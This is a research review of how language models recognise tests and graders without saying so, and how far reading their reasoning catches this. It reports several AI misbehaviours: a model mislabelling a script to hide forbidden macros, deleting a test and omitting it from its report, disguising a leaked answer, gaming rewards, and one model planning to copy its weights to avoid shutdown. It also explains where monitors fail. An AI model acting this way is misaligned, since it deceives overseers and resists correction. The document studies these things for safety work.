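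The measure depends on how readily the model puts its suspicion into words. If training had taught a model never to write such sentences, their probability could stay close to zero even when its activations clearly represented a test. A probe or an autoencoder would have a better chance of detecting that representation. The chosen sentence is also ambiguous, because a user who asks for something dangerous "might be testing" the model's limits out of curiosity rather than as part of an evaluation, and Fortress consists of requests about serious risks. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, since the less ambiguous "This is clearly a test" did better at the start of the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.83.

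### The system cards of 2026

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on measuring unverbalised evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of that card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, an analysis of the model's internals found it privately considering that it might be in a test. The figures by individual turn were as follows.

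| What the analysis found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs, nothing stated | 6.5% |
| Stated, no internal signs | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs of test awareness appeared in 6.8% of turns, but the model also wrote that it might be in a test in only about one in 23 of those. It stated its awareness in 1.1% of all turns, and only about a quarter of these showed clear internal signs. As on the blackmail test, reading the text and analysing the model's internals each missed cases that the other caught, so neither gives a full count.

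Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough, along with its other evidence, to claim a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases. The written statements of later models are a less dependable guide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

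The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. They come from its system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. The figures are the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

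| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The two cards measure different things, so the figures of 29% in April and 43% in November don't show a rise. A score of 6 or more requires the internal readings to connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. A model that recognised a test, didn't mention it and carried on as usual would score 5 at most and not count towards the 43%, while one that recognised the test, said so and changed course could count. The new figure therefore combines recognition with use and does not isolate the unspoken cases. The share of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 recognised the test at all could be well above 43%, and cheema complains that the card leaves this surprisingly unclear.

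The rise from 32% to 43% is more informative, because all four models went through the same kind of scoring. Even so, a judge's view that awareness shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the awareness and checks whether the choice changes. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, awareness altered Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An outside result suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports very tentatively that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

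## Do models represent what a grader will see and believe?

Suppose the coding agent has learned that summaries containing "all tests pass" earn high marks. It could write that line every time without representing anything about the reviewer. If it wrote the line only when she couldn't check it, it would have to represent what she can see. If it chose wording to make her believe the failed test had passed, it would have to represent that false belief as a goal.

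Researchers have described several models whose internals seemed to concern a grader that their text never mentioned. Most of this evidence is about the scoring rule, some is about what the grader can see, and very little is about what the grader will wrongly believe.

### A false label in a script

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task whose instructions forbade Python, scripts and macros (short programs that automate steps inside an application such as a spreadsheet). Mythos Preview used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called No_macro_used to "True". Nothing else in the script used this variable, and the model wrote nothing about how anyone would grade the work.

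Anthropic's researchers read the model's activations with the verbaliser of a natural language autoencoder. At the variable's tokens, the verbaliser's descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". Other descriptions mentioned the grader's methods, such as "the grader checks file state".

If these descriptions are accurate, the model represented what the grader would inspect and a wrong result that the label might produce, which is more than a scoring rule. But "code-checking heuristics" suggests that the grader was a program that searches for certain words, and such a program has no beliefs. Predicting its output is more like knowing what an outdated photograph shows than knowing where Sally will look. Sahin and colleagues found that models use mostly the same components to handle photographs and beliefs.

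Anthropic did not test whether this apparent reasoning affected what the model wrote, so the case is evidence that the model had the representation, but not that it used it. The verbaliser may also have inferred the trick on its own, since a variable called No_macro_used above a working macro suggests one.

A simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview learned during training that scripts with a statement of compliance score well, and now adds one out of habit, regardless of who will read the script. Researchers could test this by repeating the task and telling the model that the grader opens only the finished file, never the script. A model with the habit should still add the statement, but a model trying to mislead the grader should leave it out because the grader would never see it. Researchers could also look at runs in which the model obeys the instruction. If it adds the statement just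 as often in those runs, where the statement is true, the statement probably has little to do with hiding anything.

In another training transcript from the system card, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and the prompt stated that most of its reward would come from doing so. Its fix broke another test that had been passing, and the model deleted the file containing that test. It argued that "removing a file is different" from modifying one, and later reported that all five tests passed but didn't mention the deletion. It never wrote about grading, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned the grader at about 10% of tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this".

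That phrase suggests that the model expected the grader to notice the deletion. If so, leaving the deletion out of the report would not have fooled the grader, and the transcript is better evidence that the model was concerned about a penalty than that it was trying to create a false belief.

Anthropic also examined this transcript with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler patterns called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. It suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature, and it still trusts the verbaliser here because grading came up in its output at so many tokens. That may be right, but repetition protects only against random errors, and the verbaliser's output might tend to mention graders whenever a model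 breaks a rule during a coding task.

The clearest sign that a model wanted to create a false belief comes from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which put part of that aim into words. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model accidentally wrote too broad a search and saw the answer. It then submitted that number without disclosing the leak, and widened the uncertainty range around it to look "tight but not implausibly tight". A description of its activations was more direct: "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

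The model already knew the exact figure, so it seems to have widened the range to an ordinary width to make readers think it had estimated the number. But a careful monitor could have caught this without reading any activations, because the written reasoning contains the word "implausibly", which is about how the answer will look to someone. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

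### An even answer to a request for an odd number

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further and changed a model's representation of its reward. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The prompt also contained a one-line formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it Opus almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

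The descriptions of the model's activations did mention that even numbers earned a reward, that this might be a test of alignment, and that the model had not yet settled on odd or even. To see whether the reward information affected the answer, the researchers edited descriptions and steered with the difference, as they had with the rhyming couplet. They chose the token that closes the formula, where the model strongly encoded the reward, and changed "reward" to "penalty" so that even numbers lost points. They averaged the resulting difference over five descriptions of that token and added it to the model's activation only at that token.

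Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than when the researchers added a random direction. Every answer was still a number, so the edit had not just disrupted the model. This experiment also avoids a weakness of the couplet experiment, where the edit contained the word that the model went on to write. Here the edit inserted "penalty", and the model changed the kind of number it gave.

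Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service. The result is good evidence that, in one artificial setting, one model used something it didn't mention, but it can't show how common this is.

Opus used a scoring rule printed in the prompt, and a formula cannot see or believe anything. Opus may not even have been pursuing a reward. It might have taken the formula as a hint that whoever wrote the prompt preferred even numbers, and followed that preference over the user's. Changing "reward" to "penalty" would reverse this hint too. However, Opus gave even numbers more often as the researchers increased the reward in the formula, which counts against this reading because the size of a reward shouldn't matter much to a model that is only looking for an instruction. But a larger number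 might also make the formula stand out more.

Another possibility is that the model has learned by association to do whatever appears next to words like "reward". *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* introduced this kind of test and ran it on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. The model did not follow the hint when it was labelled "cost" or "loss", but over training it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". By the end, it could also decode and act on a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It must have been responding to the hint's meaning, at least in that version of the test. But o3 worked this out in writing, so we can't assume the result holds for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning.

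A better test would make the scoring differ from the printed rule. For example, the prompt could add that the scoring program has a bug and counts 7 as even. Answering 7 would then meet both the user's request and the program's criterion. A model that represents how the program will score each answer should often choose 7, while one that has only learned to follow words such as "reward" should keep giving numbers that are actually even.

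### A model taught its grader's biases

Researchers can know that a model has information about its grader if they trained it on that information. Marks and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that they trained to exploit its reward system. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score another model's outputs during training. According to the study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

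Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder on this model, using only general text that didn't mention the study. They gave the model nine prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe, and read the activation just before it began its reply. As the autoencoder trained, its descriptions increasingly mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. Without access to the model's training data, an AI agent that could talk to the model and read such descriptions was able to work out why the model behaved oddly.

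This is mostly knowledge of what a grader likes. To represent a preference as a *bias*, though, the model also has to distinguish what the grader approves of from what is actually good, much as a false-belief task requires participants to distinguish Sally's belief from the truth. But Sally's belief depends on what she saw, while a reward model's supposed preference for chocolate is always the same. Haiku could learn that preference from the documents as a fixed fact, without considering what the grader had seen in any particular case.

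The risk that the verbaliser adds its own inferences is greater here, because the model it was copied from had already learned the contents of the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the descriptions as drawing out knowledge the model has, which is reasonable for an audit meant to discover what a model knows. But a claim about what the model represents while it writes a recipe depends heavily on whether the explanation was in the activation or in the verbaliser.

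The other readings don't settle this. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The later-layer autoencoder missed the references to reward models, though its output often mentioned particular biases. But earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias at the successful autoencoder's layer. The model may represent the reason for its behaviour around the middle of the network and only the behaviour itself in later layers.

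A learned association would easily explain why the model acts on the 47 biases, because training rewarded it for doing so. But if the model also acts on the five biases left out of that training, it must be using what it read in the documents. A stronger test would be to add a document reporting that developers had corrected one of the 47 biases, and check whether the model stops acting on that bias.

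### Changing what the grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran an experiment of this sort on versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not just imitate behaviour it had read about.

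The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often treat such statements as a trap. Naming only one party's preference also proved misleading. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law and adopted the style. Giving the grader and the leadership opposing preferences avoids this problem, because the model can't please both.

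In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. The researchers counted how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

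Both copies had the same history of rewards, so a learned association between a phrase and a high score cannot by itself explain the 78-point difference. The difference has to come from the documents' descriptions of the grader. More attention to honesty in general is also an unlikely cause, because both sets of documents discussed honesty and task completion.

The experiment varied what the grader wanted, not what it had seen or believed. A model could break its promise without thinking that anyone would be misled. Højmark and colleagues also measured behaviour rather than activations, and the late version often stated its choice in its reasoning. But on the team's tests for this tendency, the two versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts and wrote about the grader in only 30–32%, so at least 7% of transcripts must have contained such an action without any written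 mention of the grader.

Other, less detailed evidence comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish training tasks that were easy to cheat on from those where cheating was harder. This distinction grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

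The Fable 5 result is stronger than the macro case because it includes an intervention, and stronger than the odd-number experiment because it comes from the model's own training. But it may not involve anyone's beliefs. The weakness of the tests is a fact about the task, and a model can exploit it without representing what a grader will see or conclude. To test whether a model represents the grader's knowledge, researchers would need to vary only what the grader has learned, keeping the scoring rule and the weakness of the tests constant.

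### When models reason about graders openly

Models have shown much more detailed reasoning about overseers in their written text. In March 2026, OpenAI published examples from o3 in a study of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. In one example, the instructions forbade the model to use code. It reasoned about whether anyone could tell, and concluded that "they will see I executed code" because its tool use would be visible. This reasoning about what an overseer could see changed the model's plan.

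*A Toy Environment* also varied what overseers would see. The researchers told o3 that a human would review its reasoning whenever it disobeyed the user. The late version still sometimes followed the hint, and in some of those runs it had decided that the threat was a bluff, reasoning that there was too much data for anyone to review. One of the researchers describes passages with more layers of reasoning about overseers, in which the model considers what they would want it to think they want. These passages were so tangled that they could be interpreted in almost any way.

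*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how o3 responded to a version of the odd-number prompt. It wrote in its reasoning that it should give an even number, then ignored the user's request and answered 4. Opus gave the same kind of answer without mentioning the reward. A reader of the transcripts would learn why o3 disobeyed but would have to guess Opus's reason.

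Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models, even though its tasks did not mention training or future models. It sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman suspect that this habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. They noticed it simply by reading transcripts, and it concerns what training will do to the model rather than what any overseer believes.

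Open reasoning about oversight can also disappear. In one OpenAI test that gives a model a reason to falsify a log, o3's written reasoning showed metagaming in 54.9% of runs late in reinforcement learning, but in only 2.7% by the time OpenAI released it. Misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Later training may have taught o3 either to behave well for better reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell these two explanations apart.

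## Can unspoken recognition of a test change what a model does?

Developers test models to predict how they will behave in ordinary use. If a coding agent recognises a staged job but writes the same summary it would write for a real one, the recognition does no harm to that prediction. It matters only if behaviour depends on it, and researchers look for this as a gap between two rates:

gap = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate of the same behaviour in ordinary use

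Suppose the staged job sits in a folder called "eval_sandbox", and the agent reports a failed test that it would have left out of a real summary. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes three routes by which a cue like this folder name could have changed the summary:

- **Explicit reasoning.** The agent writes "this looks like a test, so I should list the failure", and then lists it.
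- **Reasoning that never names the test.** The agent writes "a professional summary lists every failure", a thought it would not have had without the cue.
- **No reasoning at all.** The agent writes only about the code, or writes no reasoning, and the failure appears in the summary anyway.

Someone reading the reasoning would catch the agent in the first case, see an innocent-looking sentence in the second, and see nothing in the third.

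### A habit that appears only in tests

To tell these routes apart, researchers need a behaviour that a model shows in tests only because they are tests. Tim Hua and colleagues created one by training an open model, Llama Nemotron, on invented documents about code style. In the simplest version of the experiment, according to the documents, evaluators like type hints and ordinary users prefer code without them. Type hints are short notes in Python code that show what kind of value a function expects. If the trained model adds more type hints in a test than in ordinary use, it has recognised the test and acted on it.

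UK AISI gave this model coding problems and told it either that it was being evaluated or that it was in public use. When it could reason first, it used type hints in about 70% of evaluations and 12% of public-use cases, and its reasoning mentioned the evaluation in nearly all of the cases that made up the difference. When told to answer without reasoning, it still used them in about 25% of evaluations, compared with 11% of public-use cases. Being told about the evaluation could therefore change this model's behavior directly, without written reasoning, but the effect was fairly weak.

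The first result doesn't show that the remarks about the evaluation caused the type hints, so it is less reassuring than it looks for anyone who reads the reasoning. For each response that mentioned the evaluation, UK AISI had the model try again, up to 20 times, until it produced one that didn't. If the remarks had caused the type hints, the rate should have dropped to about 10%, the level in ordinary use. Instead, the model used type hints in about half of the new responses.

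UK AISI estimates that this would bring the overall rate in evaluations to about 40%. Of those 40 percentage points, it attributes 10 to ordinary coding style, 15 to the direct route and 15 to reasoning that never names the test. The split is rough because UK AISI took the figure for the direct route from the runs without reasoning and assumed that this route works equally well when the model reasons. The program that searched for remarks may also have missed some. Small changes to the prompts' wording also altered the results a good deal, even though the prompts announced the evaluation outright.

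In an earlier experiment on a related version of Hua's model, steering towards "evaluation" or "deployment" changed the rate of type hints even when the model wrote no reasoning. The model often reasoned when told not to, so the researchers had to discard 17% of the answers in one comparison and 60% in another. A reader who repeated a version of the experiment with more questions and a further-trained model found that steering still had an effect, but that without steering the gap had vanished.

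Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of evaluation. A gap of 7.0% between test-like and ordinary prompts remained in a Nemotron model with the type-hint habit, and a gap of 65.3% remained in a smaller Qwen3.5 model with the same habit. The share of a habit that remains after this procedure can evidently vary greatly between models, so neither figure is a good guide to what a third model would do.

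Probes that Montoya and colleagues trained on prompts unrelated to coding could still distinguish the two contexts after the remarks were gone, with an AUROC of 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen3.5. These results alone don't show that the internal signal the probes detected produced the type hints.

### Training the words away

In August 2026, researchers published an experiment in which they trained two model organisms to stop mentioning tests in their reasoning, left the answers alone, and checked whether the test-only behaviour survived. One was a version of Hua's model. The other was RogueQwen, a modified Qwen3-32B with a strong drive to keep itself running, which it hides with extreme flattery whenever it suspects a test. The training examples didn't refer to either test-only behaviour or include any of the cues that the researchers later used to signal a test.

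| | Hua's model, before | Hua's model, after | RogueQwen, before | RogueQwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the test, when tested | 22% | About 0% | 99% | 67% |
| Test-only behaviour, when tested | 14% (type hints) | 3% | About 86–89% (flattery) | About 86–89% |
| Same behaviour in ordinary use | 6% | 1% | 10% | 29% |

When Hua's model was retrained and stopped mentioning tests, the gap in its use of type hints between tests and ordinary work shrank from 8 percentage points to 2, or about five answers out of 256. Some of the drop in type hints had nothing to do with tests, since the model also used fewer in ordinary work. Retraining also made the model less reliable. It failed to finish about 17% of its responses, up from 3%, and the reported rates exclude these.

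RogueQwen kept flattering and accepted its own shutdown in tests as readily as before, though its hidden drive would otherwise lead it to resist. This result is limited because RogueQwen still mentioned the test in two-thirds of its responses and could have been flattering for the reason it gave there. A longer round of training cut the mentions to about 30% and flattery to about 72%, but it also left the model with 59% of its responses unfinished, so the researchers did not rely on that version.

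The better evidence comes from responses to tests in which RogueQwen's reasoning treated the situation as real. It flattered the user in 19% of these before retraining and 69% afterwards. The number of such responses also grew from 145 to 360, presumably because many that would once have identified a test now treated the scene as real and flattered all the same. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean RogueQwen had become more inclined to flatter in tests. After retraining, its written reasoning about the situation no longer predicted whether it would flatter. When the reasoning did identify a test, RogueQwen flattered nearly every time, both before and after retraining.

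In one exchange, a user says that some temporary containers will be stopped that night, that the model is running in one of them, and asks whether there is anything to save. In its reasoning, the retrained model takes this at face value and plans to copy its own weights to a safer place, but in its answer it gushes about the user's thoughtfulness and says it is perfectly content. Such plans appeared in 8% of responses to tests before retraining and 25% afterwards, although the researchers had not trained for or against them. The plans are a more alarming warning sign than the one a monitor would have lost through retraining.

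### The reflex explanation

The researchers think the cue triggers RogueQwen's flattery automatically, regardless of what the model has just reasoned. Its makers had given it an extra round of training so that it would flatter in tests even with its reasoning switched off.

Two findings from before the retraining support this explanation. With reasoning off, RogueQwen still flattered in almost every test, while Hua's model used type hints no more often in tests than in ordinary work. And when RogueQwen treated a situation as real in its reasoning, it flattered in 19% of responses with a test cue and 9% without one, so the cue had some effect that the reasoning didn't reflect. However, a reflex tied to test cues would not explain why flattery in ordinary use rose from 10% to 29%. That rise may just be a side effect of the retraining.

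RogueQwen could have a reflex like that of the agent that becomes scrupulous whenever a job looks staged. Such a reflex doesn't require a model to represent anything an auditor has seen or will conclude.

The researchers caution that someone trained this reflex into the model deliberately, and they don't know whether models that learn on their own to behave differently in tests have anything like it. They are just as cautious about Hua's model, whose clear result may also reflect how it was built. The two models differ in their underlying network, cue and behaviour, so two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered.

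UK AISI and Montoya and colleagues removed the remarks by regenerating responses, and type hints survived. This method leaves the model unchanged and selects a response that doesn't mention the test. The August researchers removed the remarks by retraining the model, and type hints fell from 14% to 3%. But retraining alters the network, and may have weakened the recognition itself, or its link to type hints, along with the tendency to talk about it. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the remarks had been causing the type hints.

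### Steering ordinary models

Researchers put all of these habits into the models on purpose. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that nobody had trained to treat tests differently. They found passages of the models' reasoning that described the situation as a possible test, and trained a probe to distinguish activations in those passages from activations in passages that did not. They then edited the weights in the parts of the network most closely aligned with the probe's direction. This method is related to steering, which changes activations instead of weights.

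The edits did change the models' responses. On a sample from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 23% of QwQ-32B's responses originally expressed suspicion of an evaluation. Editing the model in one direction lowered this to zero, and editing it in the other raised it to 55%.

To see whether the models' actions changed too, Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 harmful tasks that required a software tool, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had a realistic version, which might name Stanford University, and an obviously artificial one, which might name "Test University". The table shows the share of tasks that each model carried out.

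| Model | Version of the task | Unedited | Edited to suspect tests less | Edited to suspect tests more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Realistic | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | Artificial | 70% | 53% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | Realistic | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Artificial | 38% | 68% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Realistic | 12% | 9% | 28% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Artificial | 21% | 15% | 40% |

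QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when they more strongly suspected they were being tested, perhaps because nothing seemed to be at stake. Qwen3 did far more harm when its suspicion was weaker. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that unspoken recognition of the test had been reducing the harm Qwen3 did, and that its good behaviour in a safety test might not carry over to real use.

That conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Qwen3 also complied slightly more when edited to suspect tests *more*, which is not what we would expect if suspicion reduced compliance. The edits meant to reduce suspicion could be up to five times as strong as those meant to increase it. Any use of the tool with something filled in counted as compliance, even if the model undermined it. In one published example, Qwen3 writes a fake endorsement from the actor Dwayne Johnson and adds a note saying that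 it is fictional. On the study's other two sets of requests, including HarmBench, the edits made no significant difference to compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the language model they used as a judge there may have missed partial refusals.

The conflicting directions make more sense if models recognise more than one kind of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks in a model's reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from those such as "the user is testing my boundaries". The first kind gives the model a reason to comply, and the second a reason to refuse. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the first kind than with the second. The researchers also inserted such remarks into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 they tried shifted compliance in the expected direction. An edit that raises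 "test awareness" as a single quantity could therefore make a model either more or less compliant.

### When the steering direction contains more than recognition

Even a clean change in behaviour after steering would not prove that recognising the test caused the change. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in QwQ-32B, one of the models that Abdelnabi and Salem had edited. They looked for neurons, the individual units inside each layer, whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then held those neurons at their average value for the rest of the reasoning.

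With 5,000 neurons held fixed, QwQ almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused fewer harmful requests as the number of fixed neurons grew, the opposite of what Abdelnabi and Salem had found in the same model. The tasks and methods differed, so both results could be correct, but nobody can yet say in general whether suspecting a test makes QwQ safer or more dangerous.

Feng and colleagues then looked only at questions on which QwQ mentioned no test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons in place still lowered its refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. On these questions the intervention had no remarks about tests to remove, so it must have changed something unspoken.

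It is tempting to call that something unspoken recognition. But the neurons also contribute directly to a pattern of activations that makes the model refuse. To measure this, Feng and colleagues ran a further condition in which they held the neurons in place but preserved their contribution to the refusal pattern. If A is the refusal rate with no intervention, B the rate with the full intervention and C the rate with the refusal pattern preserved, then:

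B − A = (B − C) + (C − A)

The first bracket is the effect of disturbing the refusal pattern itself, which accounted for 48–57% of the fall. The second bracket can be divided by whether QwQ had originally mentioned a test. Responses that had mentioned one accounted for only 4–10% of the fall, which could be zero given the margin of error, and those that hadn't accounted for the remaining 39–47%. This last share is the most that unspoken recognition could have contributed in those responses, because the intervention may also have changed other things inside the model.

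About half of one apparent effect of test recognition was a side effect of the method. Studies that steer a model away from "test" and then see it misbehave may have the same problem, because the direction they use could overlap with the one for refusal.

### What this means for frontier models

Most evidence suggests that frontier models behave better when they suspect a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. According to UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, quotes a similar finding from an Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one direction, which contrasted testing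 with conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while other directions and random controls had much smaller effects.

The random controls make it unlikely that steering simply damaged the model, but they don't rule out an overlap between recognition and refusal. The intervention on the Anthropic model also reduced how often it mentioned tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unspoken recognition.

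Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning, but this tests only the effect of recognition that the model puts into words. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models. They also cite evidence that models trained on information about how evaluations are designed can score as safer without mentioning a test.

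Most open models rarely mention being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on scenarios that give an AI agent an opportunity for misconduct, and found almost no mention of testing in most of them. Such remarks depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, and even capable models stopped making them when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on the situation. Heidari and colleagues similarly found no statement of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark, although their probes could distinguish tests from real conversations. A prompt's probe score barely helped predict whether the model would mention a test, and for most models it did no better than a score from a random direction.

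A model may often recognize tests even if it rarely mentions them, as the readings from Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. That model also mentioned being evaluated less often than its predecessor did, but it identified tests far more often when asked afterwards.

The most direct demonstration that unspoken recognition can change behaviour again comes from a model organism. The second experiment in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates a direction for recognising the test from one for choosing the behaviour. Steering with a recognition direction made the test-only behaviour more common without a matching increase in remarks about being tested. When the model did make such remarks, they seemed to strengthen the behaviour. If ordinary models work like this, preventing the remarks would weaken the effect of recognition without removing it.

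Model organisms like these show that recognising a test can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, and that a model can stop mentioning tests while still behaving the same way in them. But they can't show how often either happens in unaltered models, because their makers chose the cue, the behaviour and, to some extent, how one leads to the other.

Their awareness also tends to be narrow. In an alignment audit, RogueQwen identified the test in its reasoning almost every time, but it did so only about 1% of the time when its instructions plainly said it was in a capability evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answers when it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The model added the symbol to nearly all its answers in one multiple-choice benchmark, but hardly ever did so in agentic tasks, even when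 told outright that it was being evaluated. A frontier model that has learned about many kinds of tests during training would probably respond to a much wider range of cues.

Results from a different model organism suggest that models don't always leave their recognition of oversight unspoken. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) never taught their model to act differently when watched, but it learned to do so. When it complied under monitoring, it reasoned openly about oversight in 92–100% of cases.

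The kind of behaviour probably matters too. Adding a type hint or a compliment takes no planning, so a cue can easily trigger it directly. UK AISI points out that the model may need to work out more complicated behaviour in writing. By that reasoning, direct triggering is most plausible for simple, well-practised responses, such as refusing a harmful request or listing a failed test, and less plausible for a cover-up that has to fit the details of an unfamiliar job.

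## How much can a reader of the model's reasoning miss?

The main argument for chain-of-thought monitoring is that a model cannot carry out a long deception without writing down some of its reasoning. An agent that spends an afternoon hiding a failed test from a reviewer has to make many decisions, each of which depends on earlier ones. The argument doesn't cover an agent that makes one small decision, such as leaving the failed test out of its summary because nobody will open the log.

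### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on how information moves through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. As a transformer produces a token, information passes through its layers from the first to the last. Later tokens can use the results computed for earlier ones, but only in higher layers than the ones that produced them. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes a token and then reads it.

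Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If every step needs the result of the previous one, the model can do at most 60 steps before it has to write something. For a calculation of 600 steps, it would have to write down intermediate results at least nine times. Real steps don't match layers this neatly, but there is always some limit, and beyond it the text serves as the model's working memory.

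This shows only that the text must contain something the model uses, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn to write from human language and, by default, use written reasoning much as people do. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so its reasoning can contain things that training has taught it to keep out of its answers.

The agent needs very little computation to notice that the reviewer has not seen the log, especially if that is in its instructions. It needs little more to decide on that basis whether to list a failed test, and a trained habit such as RogueQwen's flattery may need no written reasoning at all. But to hide the failure from the reviewer all afternoon, the agent would have to work out what else she might look at, what she would conclude from it, and whether its next message fits its earlier ones. Someone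 reading the reasoning should therefore expect to catch a long plan like this but miss the small decision about one test. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms probably need long plans, and if so, the reader would catch the planning behind those harms.

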